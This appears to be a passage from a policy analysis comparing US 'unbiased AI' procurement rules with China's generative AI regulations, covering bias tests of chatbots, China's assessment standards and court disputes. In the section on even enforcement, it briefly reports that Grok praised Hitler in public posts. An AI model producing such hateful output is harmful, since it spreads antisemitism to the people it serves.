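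Enforcement had not begun by March 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote that the administration had not yet applied them to anyone. She also criticized the instruction to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", because most of the big developers already had contracts. Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and called the company "woke", but this followed a dispute over military use.

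### How far American models lean

In the best-known test of slant in current models, the Washington Post put about 30 political questions to each of six chatbots in 2026 and checked whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 43% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which nearly always gave both sides. 商傳媒 reported that Claude never gave only right-leaning arguments.

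The Post had told the chatbots to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old, which left little room for a second point of view. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these conditions one at a time. It also dropped questions with a fringe option, such as whether the United States should conquer other territories for resources, and kept those on which at least 30% of Democrats favored the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favored the right-leaning one.

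| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Replication without any of the Post's instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT answers an ordinary question. Even the Post's instruction not to give "the essay" a title seems to have affected the answers, possibly because the word "essay" suggests arguing for one side.

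*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* still found a slant under a stricter scoring, which counted an answer as slanted if it mentioned both sides but preferred one. On that measure, 73% of GPT-5.5's answers leaned at least slightly left, compared with about 30% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-of-center answers were moderate, and only about 11% of all its answers took solidly left positions. The judges were AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose products were being tested, though the author checked samples by hand. The author openly criticizes Trump's policy, which makes the finding of a remaining left lean more credible.

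Anthropic's own evaluation used prompt pairs and gave much more flattering results. In late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic*. These figures don't contradict the Post's, and not only because the models are newer. Prompt pairs test whether a model helps conservatives and progressives equally well when they ask for something. Taking a side in answer to a neutral question is closer to what GSA means by "unsolicited" content, and prompt pairs don't test for that.

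The choice of grader also affects the score. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two AI graders, which disagreed about some pairs. When both sides got helpful answers but one was more persuasive, Claude marked the pair as uneven, apparently because it gave more weight to whether the answers matched in substance and presentation. A vendor that chooses its own grader can therefore influence the result, which supports Hickok's objection.

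### Evidence about intent

None of these tests shows that a developer slanted a model on purpose, and some results suggest otherwise. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its chatbot Arya on conservative principles. In the Post's test, Arya still gave only left-leaning arguments half the time, twelve times as often as it gave only right-leaning ones. China's DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time, and its developers have no obvious reason to favor American Democrats. These models more likely absorbed the slant from shared sources of text or from other models' outputs.

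Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports a similar result for seven chatbots given political quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale. Except for Grok's, their scores had not changed much as politics in Washington shifted. If companies were adjusting their models' politics to suit whoever held power, the scores should have moved more.

The LessWrong critique suggests several ways a slant could arise by accident. Developers train models to trust scientific journals and public health agencies, whose positions on climate change or vaccines sound liberal in American politics. Developers also train models to avoid bigotry, and if hateful text in the training data often appears alongside ordinary conservative opinions, the models may learn to avoid both. The critique cites 2024 research by Fulay and colleagues, who trained reward models (the programs that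 score answers during post-training) to favor truthful statements and found that they tended to lean modestly left.

That last result suggests that the executive order's two principles can conflict. A developer that trains only for truth may get a model that fails a neutrality test, and would then have to deliberately adjust the model's politics to correct the lean. The result doesn't show that the left is right about everything, since a list of "truthful" statements can have a slant of its own. Companies also make deliberate choices about how their models handle race and sex, as Gemini's pictures showed. But under the "intentionally" test, developers would not be held responsible for most of the slant that testers have measured.

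Truth-seeking would be the easier principle to enforce, and current models often fall short of it. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). A strict standard of truthfulness on such questions might disqualify every chatbot that agencies could buy.

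## Is the United States doing what China does?

China's main rules for generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government agencies issued jointly and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses generative AI services to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, and democracy and freedom as the Communist Party understands them. It also bans obscenity, false information, and content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, encourages separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or harms "the nation's image".

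Parts of the Chinese regulation resemble the American rules. Article 7 requires providers to improve the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, and Article 4 requires them to prevent discrimination by race, sex, faith and other traits. Words like "objectivity" therefore don't distinguish the two systems. But the American rules have no equivalent of China's duty to uphold a state list of values, or of its ban on harming the nation's image, a ban that true statements can violate.

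The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or a company's internal use. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service or criminal charges. If a foreign service breaks the rules, regulators can have it blocked. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that China blocks Western chatbots, and that the authorities took down nearly a million pieces of AI-generated content in one three-month period.

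Services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. This is formally a registration process, but ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy, as writing that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them, which made the process work like a license. Lawyers cited in the same article say that many firms now only have to register their assessments. By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

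### The test and its pass marks

The current national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but one of its stated purposes is to support the filing process. The standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 safety risks in its English translation, including eight under violations of core socialist values and nine under discrimination. The rest concern commercial wrongs, other people's rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

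At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must contain none of the 31 risks. An appendix "for reference" describes how to test this:

- The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, with 50 or more for each risk under core socialist values and discrimination, and updates it monthly.
- It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and checks the answers by hand, then repeats the exercise with keyword filters or classification software.
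- It builds two further banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. From samples of at least 300, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first kind and no more than 5% of the second.

The 90% mark alone would be fairly lenient. If 400 of the 2,000 questions concerned core socialist values, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 200. A model could give forbidden answers to half of those and still pass, as long as it made no other mistakes. The refusal test is stricter, and it stops a company from passing by refusing everything about China, because the questions a model should answer include some on the country's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Companies therefore have a reason to train models to give acceptable answers on these subjects, not just to refuse.

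The numbers have hardly changed since *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260. That version put the question banks and required refusal rates in its main text. CSET, the Georgetown University center that translated the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

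### Cognitive risks

China also has an AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version came out in September 2025. It includes "cognitive risks", meaning risks that AI poses to what people believe and how they form opinions. One is the "information cocoon", in which personalized content keeps people from seeing anything they don't already agree with. Another is "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to manipulate public opinion. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a guide by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists cognitive warfare among the risks of using AI. The drafters also warned, in a passage on the social order quoted by Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, that AI was upending "conventional views on employment, childbirth, and education".

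The framework is not binding. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's risk framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. They also write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) replaced the second version in September 2026 and gives more attention to AI agents. A Chinese law professor told CCTV News, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that regulators can still use the new version as a yardstick when supervising companies.

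The idea of cognitive warfare is close to the House committee's complaint about DeepSeek, because in both cases officials treat a foreign power's influence over AI answers as a security threat. But the committee proposed no rules on what a model may tell the public.

### The case for the comparison

Most commentators who make the comparison are referring to the "woke AI" order. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, made it in AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* the day after the signing. He said the order was like China's approach because it used state power to "stamp out what it sees as disfavored viewpoints". He called the American method "softer but still coercive", because companies that want federal contracts will censor themselves.

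AP changed its comparison with China between versions of its report. In the version carried by WCCB Charlotte, AP wrote that the order "mimics China's state-driven approach". The version in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, lacks that line, and in it AP calls the order the first explicit US government attempt to shape the ideological behavior of AI. In a version dated 25 July, AP also says this and adds only that the order "has invited comparison" to China's "heavier-handed efforts". The "mimics" version is probably the earliest, because it lacks details found in the other two, such as xAI's defense contract. All three include Secreto's comparison, so AP seems to have stopped making the claim itself and left it to him.

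J.B. Branch of the advocacy group Public Citizen wrote in a DC Journal essay that the order is at best an empty threat that still makes start-ups and researchers cautious. At worst, he wrote, it becomes a "government purity test", with companies submitting models for ideological vetting, as in China. He argued that Republicans who worry about China putting communist values into its models should also worry about their own government's influence on AI training.

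The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) argues that the phrase "partisan or ideological judgments" is vague enough for agency heads to use it against whatever they dislike. In its account, a company could respond to that pressure with crude filters on subjects such as climate change, or it could train the model to treat the administration's documents as authoritative. The training would be harder to notice because the answers would still sound objective.

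This argument omits some supporting evidence from the Chinese system. Chinese regulators do not specify every forbidden answer. Companies build their own question banks, test their own models and try to guess what the regulator will accept. If much of the Chinese system works through self-censorship under a vague rule, then pointing out that the United States has no censor only partly answers the argument.

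### The defenders' reply

Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, rejected the comparison in the same AP report. He said the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda". On his reading, it only requires developers to disclose how they deliberately guide a model, which he called "pretty light touch", and does not require any company to produce or avoid any type of output. He called its rule that developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgments "the exact opposite of the Chinese requirement".

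Supporters also say the ideological control existed before the government acted. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump adviser, said that AI companies employ "squads" of people who write political policies and build them into models. If he is right, the order removes control over the answers rather than introducing it. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, likewise presented his campaign as a defense of free speech, according to *Trump's 'anti-woke AI' order could reshape how US tech companies train their models* (Bellan, 2025).

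Chilson is right that China prescribes values while the American order mainly limits encoding them. He overstates the point about outputs, since the truth-seeking principle does set requirements for answers. The rules have also changed since he spoke. The GSA clause lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content" whether or not anyone intended it, which is a small step toward Branch's vetting.

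A company that ignores the American principles can still sell the same chatbot to everyone except the federal government. This is the biggest difference between the systems:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anyone offering generative AI to the mainland public | Federal agencies, and vendors through their contracts |
| What is forbidden | Content that violates core socialist values or other laws | Under the order, untruthful answers and hidden partisan judgments that developers encode on purpose |
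| Who defines it | The party and state regulators | The White House, OMB and the buying agency |
| When testing happens | Before release and regularly afterwards | Mostly through vendors' documents before purchase, with possible government tests later |
| Pass mark | 90% of sampled answers free of 31 risks, plus refusal targets | None |
| Penalty | From a warning to suspension of the service or prosecution | Suspended use, loss of the contract and capped removal costs |
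| Appeal | Administrative review, or courts under party leadership | Contract appeals boards and independent federal courts |

Companies have a say in both countries. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei are among the organizations that drafted the Chinese standard, but they helped work out how to test for violations of core socialist values and could not challenge the values themselves. American vendors objected to GSA's draft and got the ban on partisan judgments removed. A future president can also revoke the order.

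### Does the government's buying change everyone's chatbot?

The Brennan Center argues that federal requirements for government AI products will also affect public ones, because developers build both on the same models. A student asking ChatGPT about climate change would then get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency.

China offers the best evidence that such spillover can happen. The Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, yet CAISI found party narratives in the answers of DeepSeek's downloaded models, including, to a lesser extent, those in English. It was apparently easier for DeepSeek to train one model for everyone than to keep the effects of Chinese rules inside China.

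American companies have less reason to do the same. A Chinese developer that fails to satisfy the regulator can lose its home market, while an American developer loses one large customer. The American developer can also give that customer a separate system prompt and leave the public model alone. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it believed ChatGPT was already consistent with the order, which suggests that it planned no major change. Tests in 2026 still found a left lean in OpenAI's models, and Brookings found little change in most chatbots' political scores. Nobody has shown so far that the order changed a public model, but these findings are weak evidence about the future because the GSA clause took effect only in October 2026.

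### Is neutrality a viewpoint?

Philip Seargeant, a linguist at the Open University, told Bellan that language is never neutral and that pure objectivity is "a fantasy". He asked whether it is a left-wing bias for a model to say climate science is correct. Some people will call an answer balanced only if it gives both sides, even when one side has no scientific standing. Officials who enforce neutrality therefore have to decide which questions are still open.

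That makes perfect neutrality impossible, but a rule can still be more or less even-handed. The Energy Department's clause applies to favoritism toward any party or viewpoint. The executive order is less even-handed because it names one ideology, DEI, and no conservative equivalent. Trump's speech at the signing makes the order look even more partisan. He said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to *Trump's order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says* (Belanger, 2025).

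The senator in her title is Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. He wrote to the heads of six technology companies, urging them to fight the order. He argued that Republicans were violating the First Amendment by using state power to make private companies adopt political views. Supreme Court precedent only partly supports his argument, because the government has more freedom as a buyer than as a regulator.

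In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning services on condition that the funded projects did not offer abortion counseling. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it held that the government may define what its money pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the funded program. By that logic, an agency can probably insist on a neutral chatbot for its own staff, but it would have a much weaker case for demanding changes to the version sold to the public.

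In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government generally may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on matters of public concern. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought courts might also find "unconstitutional jawboning", in which officials use threats to make private companies suppress speech. But she doubted companies would sue, since they want the contracts and fear retaliation.

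A Chinese-style rule for all chatbots would face a much higher barrier. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court wrote that it is not the government's job to correct the balance of private expression. It is less certain that a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they do. If they are protected, the Constitution rules out the central feature of the Chinese system, which is a strong point for the order's defenders.

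### Is the rule applied evenly?

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Bellan that the order discriminates against one viewpoint if the government would not ban Grok, which xAI had "deliberately engineered to give politically charged answers." Grok's system prompts had included instructions to distrust mainstream media and to refer to Elon Musk's opinions on controversial topics. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Days later, xAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and federal agencies were soon able to buy Grok through GSA. A Pentagon spokesperson said the antisemitic posts were not enough to disqualify the company, partly because several leading models had produced questionable outputs.

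The Pentagon's contract with xAI looks bad for the administration, but it isn't yet the test Lemley had in mind. The Pentagon awarded it before Trump signed the order, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google received similar contracts. Military systems may also fall under the order's national security exemption, and xAI might satisfy its disclosure exception by publishing Grok's system prompt. A fairer test would be whether a civilian agency now holds Grok to the same contract terms as ChatGPT, and there is no public record of one doing so.

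Anthropic's case is more serious. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump called it a "radical left, woke" company and ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk, as 商傳媒 reported. The label went beyond an ordinary purchasing decision because it threatened Anthropic's business with other defense contractors.

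Anthropic sued, and in March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's speech. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related supply-chain designation while it considered a separate challenge. Both rulings were preliminary. By August Trump had said that he no longer considered Anthropic a national security threat.

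The dispute offers little evidence of how agencies will enforce the Unbiased AI Principles, because it began over what the military could do with Claude and the government did not need to show that any of Claude's answers were biased. It is better evidence for the Brennan Center's warning about how this administration uses contracts. The center had cited Trump's threat to cancel SpaceX's contracts after he fell out with Musk, and Amazon's 2019 lawsuit claiming that he steered a $10 billion contract away from the company because he disliked its founder's newspaper. The president called Anthropic "woke" after it refused his terms, which makes it harder to trust officials with a vague rule against ideology. But Anthropic could refuse, keep selling Claude to the public and persuade a judge to intervene. A Chinese developer that defied its regulator would have little hope of doing the same.
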